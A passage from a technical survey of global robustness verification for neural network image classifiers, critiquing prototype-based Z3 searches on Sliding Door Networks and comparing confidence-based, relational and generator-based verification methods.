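|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 12 | 88 | 42,861 | $2^{88}$ | 95.08% | 97.80% |
| 24 and 18 | 132 | 206,143 | $2^{132}$ | 95.24% | 98.12% |
| 32 and 24 | 176 | 635,257 | $2^{176}$ | 95.32% | 98.21% |
| 40 and 30 | 220 | 1,527,771 | $2^{220}$ | 95.45% | 98.28% |

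Sun and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable. It is less than three percentage points, but it more than doubles the number of errors, and adding units does not close the gap. A likely reason is that the network is nearly linear. In a layer with 16 groups, at least 14 pass on their values unchanged for any given image. Some layers also lack one or both doors. Although the training includes a penalty that encourages both to appear, only 82% of layers in the smallest network and 96% in the largest had both when the networks were evaluated.

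The number of patterns in a layer grows with the square of the number of groups, but the total is the product of the counts for all layers. Ten layers of 16 groups each would have about $2 \times 10^{24}$ patterns, so the design only helps with shallow networks.

### Looking for suspicious shapes

In 2020, Sun and colleagues used shape to judge which regions in a complete list contain adversarial examples. They treated each region as a node in a graph and linked regions that touch. They counted two kinds of region as adversarial. One is a small island, a connected group of regions that fits inside a ball of a chosen radius. The other is a region that extends into another class's territory, so that its own class fills less than a chosen share of the ball around it.

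Neither criterion depends on what the images show, so a small island could be correct and a large region wrong. The program also finds a region's neighbours by picking random points on its edge, and it estimates sizes and volumes from random points. Its verdict is therefore an estimate, even though the list of inequalities is exact.

The experiments were small. On MNIST digits shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, the method found images that the network labelled 2 but that closely resembled correctly classified examples of 0, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Sun and colleagues tested the whole procedure on an artificial two-dimensional data set, where they could see the correct result in a plot. The program found the adversarial regions and reported that the network was not globally robust.

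### Adding a condition on meaning

The DeepGlobal framework takes its name from a conference paper, *DeepGlobal* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which also has a journal version (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2022). Sun's doctoral thesis on testing and global verification, *深度学习系统的覆盖测试与全局验证* (2023), summarises the framework. The framework first generates all potential boundaries of a Sliding Door Network, then keeps those that take effect when the network runs, and finally searches along them for inputs that are not noise.

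Zhang and colleagues describe this last step as a search that starts from any image in a region near the boundary. The program then uses an autoencoder to make the image more meaningful without leaving the region. They object that the search can be extremely slow and that it can't succeed in some regions, because they contain only "rubbish".

They put the requirement of meaning into the definition of the target instead. An adversarial dangerous region originally included everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, and so a great deal of static. Their revised definition is

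$$Ad_F = \{x \mid \exists\, y,\ i \neq j:\ \|x-y\|_p \le \epsilon,\ f(y)_i = f(y)_j \ge f(y)_k \ (\forall k \neq i,j),\ \tilde F(y) = i\},$$

where $\tilde F(y)$ is the class that a human expert would give to $y$. The point $y$ lies on the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$, but a person clearly sees an $i$. A tiny change can then take $y$ to the side where $j$ wins, while the person still sees an $i$. An image in such a region is not necessarily misclassified, only close to a place where misclassification begins.

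The last condition also keeps the definition from penalizing good classifiers. If we gradually turn a 4 into a 9, every classifier must change its label somewhere. A good one does so where people are unsure too, and the definition excludes those images because they have no definite class. A classifier without any adversarial dangerous regions would have its entire boundary among ambiguous or meaningless images.

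A person cannot judge every candidate $y$, so Zhang and colleagues need a substitute for $\tilde F$. They assume that a meaningful image of class $i$ does not differ greatly from the decoded prototype $P_i$, and define the meaningful region of the class as all images $y$ with $\|y - P_i\|_p \le r$. They describe $r$ as chosen in advance and generally much larger than $\epsilon$.

### The constraints given to Z3

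Zhang and colleagues wrote the problem for Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas that can include arithmetic. Given a set of constraints, Z3 tries either to find values that satisfy all of them or to prove that no such values exist. To find a boundary point between target class $i$ and boundary class $j$ under one activation pattern, the program combines five sets of constraints:

- *Input:* every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
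- *Activation pattern:* in each layer, all units in the chosen active door are positive and all units in the chosen inactive door are negative.
- *Forward pass:* each layer's values follow from those of the layer before, multiplied by $\alpha$ in the active door, by 0 in the inactive door and by 1 elsewhere.
- *Boundary:* classes $i$ and $j$ have equal scores, and no other class scores higher.
- *Meaning:* every pixel of $y$ differs from the same pixel of $P_i$ by less than $r$.

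Once each unit is fixed as active or inactive, the constraints are all linear. The program goes through these activation patterns one at a time and saves one suitable image for each pattern where Z3 finds one.

The second set does not require a door to be the *first* suitable group, so one image could satisfy several patterns. To prevent this, the program requires each new image to violate at least one condition of every pattern already checked. This works as long as patterns with earlier doors are checked first. But it makes the problem harder, because each exclusion can be met by violating any one of several conditions, and there are tens of thousands of exclusions near the end of a search through 42,861 patterns.

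The forward-pass code printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper does not match the definition of the network, because it uses the index of a group as the index of a unit. With groups of four, the constraints for the third group would apply to units 3 to 6 instead of 9 to 12, and would link all four to the value of a single unit. The activation conditions in the same paper use the correct numbering, so this looks like a mistake in the printed code, and the code used for the experiments may not contain it.

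A more serious limit is that the algorithm saves at most one image per pattern. Within one pattern, the boundary is usually a large flat surface, and a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around one of its points covers only a small part of that surface. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the saved images a complete set that supports the adversarial dangerous regions.

Even the two-pixel example from the background section shows this, though its classifier is linear and so has only one pattern. With $r = 0.4$ around the prototype (0.8, 0.2), the boundary inside the region is the segment from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6). If Z3 returns the midpoint of this segment and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the ball around that point covers half of the segment. With 784 pixels, the boundary can extend in 783 directions, and the share covered would be tiny. Saving the constraints themselves would be better, because they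 describe the whole piece of boundary exactly.

### What the experiments covered

Zhang and colleagues trained Sliding Door Networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each data set they also trained an autoencoder for 100 passes through the data. Its encoder and decoder were both two-layer ReLU networks with 256 hidden units. They published pictures of the ten decoded prototypes for each data set.

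They then searched for boundary points between each class and the next: 0 with 1, 1 with 2, up to 9 with 0. If Z3 found nothing within a time limit, which they do not specify, they tried other boundary classes until they had a result or ran out of classes. They also changed the boundary condition from a tie to $f(y)_i = f(y)_j - \epsilon$, with a small positive $\epsilon$, to produce images in which the wrong class is slightly ahead. They present these images as adversarial examples.

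The results are pictures of selected boundary points and adversarial examples, which show that Z3 can find such images for small networks. The paper does not report how many patterns the program checked, how often it ran out of time, or whether it finished the search for any class. A complete search would cover all nine boundary classes for each target class, or 90 ordered pairs per data set, but the plan includes only ten. For a network with 42,861 patterns, the 90 pairs require about 3.9 million calls to Z3, which would take 45 days at one second per call.

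Switching to another class after a timeout is reasonable when the aim is to collect examples, but it cannot support a guarantee, because a timeout does not show whether the original pair of classes has a boundary point in the region.

The paper also gives its most important setting, the "radius of the adversarial region", as 0.2 without specifying whether this is $r$, the size of the meaningful region, or $\epsilon$, the small distance around a boundary point. If it is $\epsilon$, the allowed change is 51 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, which is clearly visible, and $r$ must be much larger. If it is $r$, the meaningful region is very small compared with the variety of handwritten digits.

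Zhang and colleagues also did not test the prototypes on people. They base their claim of explicit semantics only on the pictures. The claim is plausible for MNIST, and a blind naming test would probably confirm it for most digits. But the definition of an adversarial dangerous region requires the boundary point $y$, rather than the prototype, to be recognisable. The solver may return any image in the region, including one in which many pixel values differ from the prototype's by almost $r$ in either direction. A naming test would therefore have to include the boundary points.

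### Is this different from a local check?

The "fundamental difference" that Zhang and colleagues see is a difference in aims. The table compares what the two kinds of check do.

| | Local check at a test image | Search around a decoded prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | A real image | The decoded average of a class |
| Radius | So small that a person sees no change of class | Large enough, ideally, to include the whole class |
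| Question | Does the answer change anywhere in the ball? | Where in the ball do two classes tie? |
| If the solver finds an image | The classifier is not robust at the test image | Someone has to judge whether the image has a clear class |
| If the solver proves there is none | The answer is the same throughout the ball | The same, if the scores change continuously |

The last row shows that the two questions are nearly the same. Suppose the scores change continuously, and the classifier assigns the prototype to class $i$ but some other image in the region to a different class. Then class $i$ must tie with another class somewhere on the straight line between the two images, which lies entirely inside the region. So if class $i$ ties with no other class in the region, every image there is assigned to class $i$. This is local robustness at $P_i$ with radius $r$, and a complete local verifier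 could check it without new theory.

With the two-pixel classifier and $r = 0.3$, the search finds no tie, which agrees with the local proof at that radius. With $r = 0.4$, it finds ties at points such as (0.5, 0.5), where a local check at radius 0.4 also fails. This classifier makes no mistakes, so the tie is a false alarm, and a person would see an image halfway between the two classes.

When a local check finds that a change too small to see alters the classifier's answer, we can treat this as an error without looking at the image, provided the original label was right. At a large radius, the true class may also have changed, so people have to judge whether each example the search finds is an error. The results are then closer to those of a test generator than to a proof.

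Verification around a class prototype has advantages over an ordinary local check. It needs only one centre per class, and it can find boundary points far from every test image. It also keeps searching after it finds the first example, so the examples come from different linear pieces of the network. A local verifier usually stops at the first counterexample, though its developers could make it continue.

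### No radius fits a whole class

To cover all meaningful images of the class 7, for example, the region would have to contain every recognisable 7. It should also contain little else, since otherwise the solver will return images that are not 7s. No radius achieves both in the max norm, which Zhang and colleagues use in their Z3 constraints.

A uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 differs from any possible prototype by at most 0.5 per pixel. If $r$ is greater than 0.5, this image is therefore in the meaningful region of every digit class, and the method would count it as an example of each.

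If $r$ is 0.5 or less, the region leaves out every real digit with a pixel that differs from the prototype by 0.5 or more. Such a digit always exists if some pixel is black in one image of the class and white in another, because the prototype's value at that pixel is at least 0.5 away from one of the two. Moving a 7 sideways by the width of its stroke is enough to produce such a pair. A better autoencoder would not help, because the argument applies however the prototype was made.

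The two-pixel example shows how the two errors trade off. If the images of class A are spread evenly over their half of the square, a region of radius 0.3 around the prototype contains half of them and no Bs. At radius 0.4, it contains 68% of the As, but nearly 6% of the region belongs to B. The region needs a radius of 0.8 to include every A, and it then covers the entire square, half of which belongs to B.

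At the paper's radius of 0.2, each of the ten regions would contain very few MNIST test images, and some may contain none. Any two images inside a region differ by less than 0.4 in every pixel, and the distances from the BaVerLy study showed that test images are rarely that close together.

Other norms do not remove the problem. A Euclidean ball limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, so it can include an image with a few very different pixels. But Euclidean distance still measures differences in pixels rather than meaning, and the ball's quadratic constraint is harder for the solver to handle.

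Zhang and colleagues recognise that one prototype per class may be too few, since people write a 7 in different ways. They propose dividing each class with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters and finds the centre of each. Each cluster then gets its own prototype and region. They show ten such prototypes for each MNIST digit and say that this approach makes the modelling finer and more global, but they report no verification results for these prototypes.

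Several small regions can fit the shape of a class better than one large region, but the argument about a black and a white pixel still applies within each cluster. A region of radius $r$ cannot contain two images that differ by $2r$ or more in any pixel, so covering a varied class with small regions takes very many prototypes. If every training image had its own cluster, the prototypes would be the autoencoder's reconstructions of the training images, and the method would be almost the same as local verification of the training set. More prototypes also require more calls to Z3. With ten per class, the number rises from 3.9 million to 39 million.

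In the thesis, Sun calls the underlying difficulty an "Oracle Problem". If simple constraints on the pixels could pick out the images of a class, we would not need the network. Sun raises this objection to verification methods that start from a specified input region, but it applies equally to a ball around a prototype. If the ball contained all the 7s and nothing else, we could identify 7s perfectly by checking whether an image lies in the ball.

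Simple regions can still be useful, because a check may not need an exact description of the class. If a region contains only 7s, as a small ball can, any image in it that the classifier labels differently is a real error. If a region contains all the 7s, a proof that the classifier's answer never changes inside it covers the whole class. But a ball containing all the 7s would also contain images of other classes, so no accurate classifier could pass the check. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, also aim to cover all meaningful inputs, but describe those inputs with probabilistic programs instead of balls.

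### When the class changes without a tie

The comparison with local robustness assumed that the scores change continuously. This is true in a ReLU network, because a unit's output is already zero when it switches off, but it may not be true in a Sliding Door Network. If one unit in the active door falls to zero, the group is no longer all positive, so the other units in it suddenly lose their multiplier $\alpha$. Another group may become the active door at the same moment, which makes its values jump upwards.

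A jump can change the class without a tie, as a tiny network shows. Its image is a single pixel $x$, and its only group has two units with the values $x - 0.5$ and 1. Let $\alpha$ be 2, let the score of class A be the output $h_2$ of the second unit, and let the score of class B always be 1.5. If $x$ is greater than 0.5, both units are positive and the network doubles them. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged:

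$$f_A = h_2 = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } x > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \end{cases}, \qquad f_B = 1.5.$$

The network labels $x$ as A when it is above 0.5 and as B otherwise, but the two scores are never equal. If the prototype of A is $x = 0.8$ and $r$ is 0.4, Z3 would correctly report that the region contains no tie. But the region includes $x = 0.45$, which the network labels B. Finding no tie therefore does not prove that the label is the same throughout the region, even if the program has checked every pattern and every pair of classes.

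The relaxed condition that Zhang and colleagues use to produce adversarial examples does not solve this, because it requires the wrong class to lead by exactly $\epsilon$, and in the example the lead is always 0.5. The graph that Sun and colleagues built in 2020 could in principle reveal such a change, because its regions also end where the doors move. Sun and colleagues even note in their proofs that units in later layers change abruptly at these places.

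Neither paper measures how often this happens in trained networks. Jumps should be common, since one can occur wherever a unit in a door reaches zero. But a jump changes the answer only if it is larger than the gap between the two highest scores. Because of the jumps, no finite Lipschitz constant limits how much a small change in the image can alter the scores, so the pixel certificates for prototypes inside a network would not work with a Sliding Door Network in general.

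The repair is simple. For every pattern, the program should ask whether the region contains an image in which a rival class scores at least as high as class $i$:

$$f(y)_j \ge f(y)_i .$$

This constraint is still linear, and it covers wrong answers on both sides of a jump. If Z3 then proved that no such image exists for any rival or pattern, the network would assign the whole region to class $i$.

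## Other ways to cover all meaningful inputs

A region around a prototype either misses members of the class or includes images of other classes. We could avoid choosing regions by requiring the same answer for every pair of nearby images:

$$\text{for all } x, x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon:\quad F(x) = F(x').$$

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

A classifier that uses more than one class can't meet this requirement. If it labels one image 4 and another 9, we can move from the first to the second in steps no larger than $\epsilon$. The label must change at some step, and the images on either side of that step violate the requirement. This argument works for any positive $\epsilon$, however good the classifier is.

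*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) points out an exception, but only very artificial functions meet its conditions. Two classes can be separated by a strip of tied scores at least $\epsilon$ wide, provided that either answer is acceptable inside the strip. For example, class A's score could rise to 0.5, stay there while the input goes from -0.5 to 0.5, and then rise again, with class B's score always equal to 1 minus class A's. Every input that scores higher for A is then more than 1 away from every input that scores higher for B.

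A network can create such a strip by declining to answer near the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds a "reject" output for this purpose. Let $K_i$ be a limit on how fast the score of class $i$ can change, in the sense of the Lipschitz constant from the section on single images. If class $j$ has the highest score, the network gives that answer only when

$$f_j(x) > \max_{i \ne j}\,\big[f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\big].$$

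A change of size $\epsilon$ lowers the score of $j$ by at most $K_j\epsilon$ and raises the score of any other class $i$ by at most $K_i\epsilon$, so $j$ still has the highest score. The classifier is therefore locally robust at every image it does not reject. In the two-pixel example, $K_i$ and $K_j$ are both 2 in the max norm. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the network rejects every image whose pixels differ by 0.1 or less, which is 19% of the square.

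### How confident must the classifier be?

We can also leave the network as it is and ask how confident an answer must be before we can rely on it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence by the lead of class $c$ over its closest rival:

$$C(x,c) = f(x)_c - \max_{k \ne c} f(x)_k .$$

A classifier is $\delta$-globally robust for class $c$ if

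$$\text{for every image } x \text{ and allowed change } x':\quad C(x,c) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = c .$$

The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest $\delta$ for which this holds. For the two-pixel classifier and changes of up to 0.05, it is 0.2, apart from the tie at exactly that value. Any image with a larger lead keeps its label, and these images make up 81% of class A. The ball around the prototype gave no such guarantee for the class.

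To find the bound, the verifier VHAGaR searches among the images whose label an allowed change can alter for the one the network classifies most confidently. It describes two copies of the network, one for the image and one for the altered image, as a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables, such as whether a unit is on, can only be 0 or 1. As the solver runs, it narrows the gap between an upper and a lower limit on the answer, so it can stop at any time with a valid range.

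Two additions together made VHAGaR 78.6 times as fast. First, it gives the solver relations between the two copies. For example, if the allowed change blackens a square, no pixel can become brighter, so the value of a first-layer unit with positive weights on the square cannot increase. Second, VHAGaR attacks many images at once to find a confidently classified one whose label changes. The solver can then ignore images classified less confidently.

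With three hours for each pair of classes, the average gap between the two limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an earlier verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted to the problem. These numbers are apparently in units of the networks' scores, and they average over very different scales, since the largest possible lead ranges from 3.3 in one network to 147 in another. The difference is still meaningful, because Marabou's upper limits were on average larger than any lead the networks could produce, which makes them useless.

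Even with a tight range, the guarantee can cover few real images. The largest network in the tests has 2,077 units and classifies MNIST digits. For changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, its bound averages 25% of the largest possible lead, while the most confident images in the data set reach about 42%, so the guarantee covers some digits, but only confident ones. For shifts of one to three pixels in each direction, the bound is 99%, and the guarantee covers almost no digits.

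The bounds also depend on the two classes. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen blackened a small square at the centre of the image, a smaller MNIST network never changed a 5 to a 4 if its lead was above 2. Ruling out a change from 5 to 0 required a lead of 13.

The bounds may be high partly because VHAGaR considers static as well as digits. On the largest network, a search among 70,000 images from the data set found label changes only at leads of up to 12% of the maximum, about half of the true bound. The more confident images that VHAGaR found could be static that happens to score highly or digits of a kind that the data set lacks. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that the search includes meaningless images because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful ones. A proof for all confident inputs covers the meaningful ones, but a counterexample may be a meaningless image.

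### Comparing two runs of a network

A local check has one unknown image, since the original image and its label are fixed, while a global check has two. The usual method, self-composition, puts two copies of the network side by side and requires their inputs to be close. This doubles the number of units and leaves many more of them undecided, because the inputs range over the whole space instead of a small ball. If $n$ units are undecided in each copy, there are up to $4^n$ combinations of their states instead of $2^n$.

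Bounding the copies separately also ignores how their values are related. Suppose two inputs between -1 and 1 differ by at most 0.1, and each passes through a ReLU. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so separate bounds allow a difference of 1, even though the true difference is at most 0.1.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that verifiers could not handle global robustness in 2017, but that later work showed verifying it was feasible. The paper suggests that trained networks may use far fewer combinations of active units than they could in theory.

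*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced the first automated method for a version that measures confidence with softmax. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the confidence is the probability of the winning class:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f(x)_i}}{\sum_k e^{f(x)_k}} .$$

The method approximates softmax with a piecewise linear function. The error grows with the number of classes, which limited the method to networks with two to five outputs, too few for the ten digits of MNIST.

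### TwoSafe and the difference between two runs

In June 2026, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, presented a faster tool, TwoSafe. It tracks both runs and the difference between them through each layer. For an input between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it writes the two inputs as

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad x' = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b',$$

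where $a$, $b$ and $b'$ can each be anything from -1 to 1. The shared variable $a$ moves the two inputs together, while $b$ and $b'$ move them apart by at most 0.1. This covers every allowed pair and no others. If the resulting bounds are inconclusive, TwoSafe halves the range of one variable and tries each half.

Athavale and colleagues also relax the definition. The 2024 version is asymmetric: if the confidence at $x$ is above a threshold $\tau$, every $x'$ within $\epsilon$ must get the same label, however low the confidence at $x'$. Their symmetric version is

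$$\|x-x'\| \le \epsilon,\ \ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau,\ \ \mathrm{conf}(x') > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x').$$

Suppose altering an image slightly changes the classifier's answer from "dog" with 95% confidence to "cat" with 60%. If the system sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person, the mistake does no harm, and the symmetric definition allows it. Without that rule, the system would accept the wrong answer, so the symmetric guarantee is useful only if someone enforces the threshold.

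The table shows the lowest threshold that TwoSafe could prove within two hours. The tests used thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99, except on the law school network, where they used only 0.6.

| Task | Inputs | ReLU units | $\epsilon$ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
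| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activities from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activities from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Athavale and colleagues compare this with the 2024 method, which its developers had tested on networks with at most 15 ReLU units. On the three larger networks, the 2024 method ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples. The increase from 15 to 500 units is large, but VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 units using a different measure of confidence.

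None of the four tasks is image classification, and the changes are small. The sensor inputs range from -1 to 1, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 is about an eighth of one step in an 8-bit image. The thresholds would probably not work for larger changes to images. In VHAGaR's largest MNIST network, a change of 0.05 per pixel can alter the label of an image with a lead of about 37. After softmax, that lead gives a confidence within $10^{-14}$ of 1, so a threshold of 0.99 would be far too low.

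A confidence threshold can also be so high that no input reaches it, which makes the guarantee empty. The two-pixel classifier's softmax confidence never exceeds 0.88, so at a threshold of 0.9 it satisfies both definitions for every $\epsilon$. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reached the required confidence and found them for every network except the one for aircraft.

### Splitting on the difference

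*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presents another way to compare two runs of a network. Its tool, SABRE, splits on which run gives a unit the larger input, rather than on whether the unit is on or off, as ordinary branch and bound does. It splits this way because the final answer depends on the difference between the runs.

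They tested SABRE on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 units. RaVeN, which computes bounds without splitting, solved 115 of them. Of the rest, SABRE solved 204, while two versions that split on individual units solved 93 and 98. On CIFAR-10, however, SABRE solved only 23 additional problems, compared with 28 and 31 for the other two. Most of that deficit came from the smallest changes, where the difference between the runs was small.

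SABRE limits how far a score can change, which is not the same as showing that the label stays the same:

$$\text{for all } x, x' \in \Omega \text{ with } \|x-x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon:\quad |f(x)_i - f(x')_i| \le \delta .$$

If this holds for every class, an image whose highest class score exceeds all others by more than $2\delta$ keeps its label after any such change that stays inside $\Omega$, because the highest score falls by at most $\delta$ and any other score rises by at most $\delta$. The result could therefore support a confidence-based guarantee.

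In the image experiments, however, $\Omega$ is only a small box around a chosen image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256 in the reported MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings. Fukuda and colleagues call the property global because both images can vary, but each check covers only inputs near one image. The 9,518 units are therefore not comparable with the 2,077 that VHAGaR handled over all inputs.

### Letting a generator define the meaningful images

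Confidence is a poor substitute for meaning, since a network can be almost certain about static. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, instead define the relevant images with a generative model. For each class $c$, a generator $G_c$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image of that class. The classifier is $\delta$-correct if, for every class,

$$\Pr_z\big[F(G_c(z)) = c\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

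Their definition of global robustness also requires the right answer for all nearby random numbers:

$$\Pr_z\big[\text{for all } z' \text{ with } \|z-z'\| \le \epsilon:\ F(G_c(z')) = c\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The change happens before the generator produces the image. It can bend a stroke or move it sideways, which may change the pixels a lot but leave the digit recognisable. This avoids the problem that no ball in pixel space fits a whole class. However, the guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary small changes to the pixels, since the generator may be unable to produce them.

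The definition only makes sense if people recognise the generated images. Fijalkow and Gupta used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They asked five people to name the digit in each of 100 generated images. People identified 96 correctly, and 63 of these looked near-perfect to everyone. This test is much closer to the naming test proposed earlier than anything Zhang and colleagues did for their prototypes.

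Fijalkow and Gupta then measured how often classifiers gave the intended answer. One GAN was trained on the standard MNIST training images, and the other on a larger set that included rotated, sheared and shifted copies, so its digits were more varied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the classifiers.

| Classifier | MNIST test images | Generated digits | More varied generated digits |
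|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.79 | 98.89 | 92.82 |
| Large | 99.80 | 99.38 | 93.80 |
| Large, trained on the larger set | 99.84 | 99.25 | 97.66 |
| Trained to resist attacks | 99.6 | 98.87 | 93.17 |

The small classifier made an error on about one in 500 test images but on one in 14 of the varied digits, a weakness the test set alone would not have revealed. Much of the drop in accuracy seems to come from the training data, because training on the larger set reduced the large classifier's error rate from 6.2% to 2.3%. Fijalkow and Gupta say the robustly trained networks do well on the varied digits, but the one in the table did slightly worse than the ordinary large network.

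Some of the errors may also come from the generator, as people could not correctly identify four of the 100 digits they were tested on. We would need a separate naming test for the more varied GAN to know how many of the 7.18% are real mistakes. The choice of training images mattered less when they came from the same source. Two GANs trained on separate halves of a larger digit collection gave similar results.

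These percentages measure correctness, not robustness. To estimate robustness, a program would draw many random inputs and run a local verifier around each one, on the generator and classifier combined. At a minute per check, 10,000 checks would take a week, and Fijalkow and Gupta considered the full test impractical. Instead, they searched for failures by starting from a generated 8 and slightly changing the random numbers that produced it to raise the classifier's score for 3. In less than a minute, they found an image that the classifier labeled differently, but a person still has to confirm that it shows an 8.

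### Describing how people write characters

Li and colleagues replace the GAN with a probabilistic program, which makes random choices according to rules that its designer can inspect. For handwriting, it can choose the strokes of a character and then vary their shape and position. Experts can build their knowledge of the class into these rules. Ideally, the program produces the full variety of a class but rarely produces an image on the border between two classes.

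Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of images that the program produces. For each image $x$, Li and colleagues consider random pixel changes within a radius $r$ and measure the share that alter the classifier's answer:

$$q(x) = \Pr_{x' \in B(x,r)}\big[F(x') \ne F(x)\big].$$

The cumulative robustness curve gives the proportion of images for which this share is at most $t$:

$$R(t) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[q(x) \le t\big].$$

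It shows how quickly robustness falls as the requirement becomes stricter. Li and colleagues tested a leading classifier for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, on images from a program that covered 50 classes. With 800 generated characters, they obtained these averages over 30 repetitions:

| Largest allowed share of changed answers, $t$ | Characters that meet it |
|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 95.0% |
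| $10^{-10}$ | 86.4% |
| $10^{-15}$ | 73.5% |

Such small shares are hard to measure. When Li and colleagues tried 100,000 random variants of each of about 25 characters, they found no failures that could help measure them at the two stricter levels. Their algorithm, ACE, uses a more careful search on 60 of the 800 characters. It repeatedly keeps the variants closest to a wrong answer and creates new ones from them, which leads it towards rare failures.

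For the other 740 characters, ACE needs only 200 variants each. It assumes that the original answer's lead is roughly normally distributed. If the average lead is 6.4 standard deviations above zero, for example, about one variant in $10^{10}$ should change the answer. ACE uses the 60 carefully searched characters to correct these predictions. The whole calculation took just under two hours on a desktop computer.

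The numbers Li and colleagues report are estimates, although they describe their approach as verification with rigorous guarantees. Even if every $q(x)$ were exact, the standard bound for 800 random characters would allow an error of nearly five percentage points at 95% confidence. The predictions for most characters add an error that this bound does not include.

A low failure rate also offers limited protection from an attacker. An image of 784 pixels has roughly $10^{374}$ one-step variants, so a failure rate of $10^{-15}$ still leaves about $10^{359}$ images that fail, and an attacker who follows the gradient might find one. The curve also uses the classifier's original answer as the reference, so a character that the classifier always misclassifies in the same way counts as robust.

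### How the methods compare

All these methods need something to stand in for the set of meaningful images. Local checks usually use a test set because, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* points out, the relevant balls have no formal description. Confidence-based checks need no test set and can prove a property of every input, but the proof may exclude most real images. Generators cover images outside the test set and exclude most static, but any meaningful image they never produce goes unchecked.

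A confidence-based proof suits a system that can refuse uncertain answers, if enough real inputs pass the threshold. A generator is better for finding failures that look like real members of a class. The sizes in the table come from published experiments and are not directly comparable, because some methods analyse the weights while others only run the network.

| Method | Inputs covered | What stands in for meaning | Result | Size reached |
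|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local check | Small balls around listed images | The test set and a small radius | Proof or counterexample | Millions of weights, and 138 million in some restricted checks |
| Search around a decoded prototype | A larger ball around each prototype | Distance from the prototype | Examples so far; a proof is possible with the repaired constraints | Small Sliding Door Networks |
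| Confidence-based check, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | All inputs with a large enough lead | Nothing; confident static counts too | Proved range for the required lead | 2,077 units, on images |
| Confidence-based check, Athavale and colleagues | All inputs in a chosen box with high softmax confidence | Nothing beyond the limits of the box | Proof, counterexample or no decision | 500 ReLU units, not on images |
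| Generative model, Fijalkow and Gupta | Images that a GAN produces | The GAN, with a small test on people | Estimate of correctness; examples of robustness failures | Small MNIST classifiers |
| Probabilistic program, Li and colleagues | Characters that the program produces, with random pixel changes | The program's rules for drawing characters | Estimate | A leading Omniglot classifier |

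## Where prototypes misrepresent a class

A test set, a generator and a prototype can each represent the images of a class. A single prototype is the smallest of these, so it omits the most, and what it omits depends on the method that produced it.

### Averages of classes with several forms

A decoded prototype starts from an average of codes. Suppose, for simplicity, that each code is a single number. If half the images of a class have the code -1 and the other half have +1, the average is 0. No image of the class has that code, and another class may lie there. If 90% of the images are at +1, the average is

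$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8,$$

which is 0.2 from the majority and 1.8 from the minority.

No other single number has a smaller average squared distance to these images, so 0.8 is the best summary by that measure, but it can still be useless for classifying the minority. Suppose a nearest-prototype classifier stores 0.8 for this class and -0.5 for another. It labels the whole majority correctly, but the minority is only 0.5 from the wrong prototype, so it mislabels every minority image. Its accuracy on the class is still 90%, which can make this failure easy to miss.

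Averaging also discards information about which features occur together. With two-pixel images again, one class could contain the images with exactly one white pixel, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another the images whose pixels are both black or both white, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both classes have the average (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey image that belongs to neither.

Averaging codes instead of pixels may avoid such blends but is not guaranteed to, because an autoencoder's training does not test the decoder's output for codes that lie between those of real images. If the decoder computed only weighted sums, decoding the average code would produce exactly the average of the rebuilt images, a blurred overlay. A non-linear decoder like the one Zhang and colleagues used can produce a sharper image, but it may be a hybrid, such as a 7 with half a crossbar.

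A simple remedy is to show the training image whose code is closest to the average. This image is always a real member of the class, but in the 90% example it always comes from the majority.

### Subgroups hidden by a good overall score

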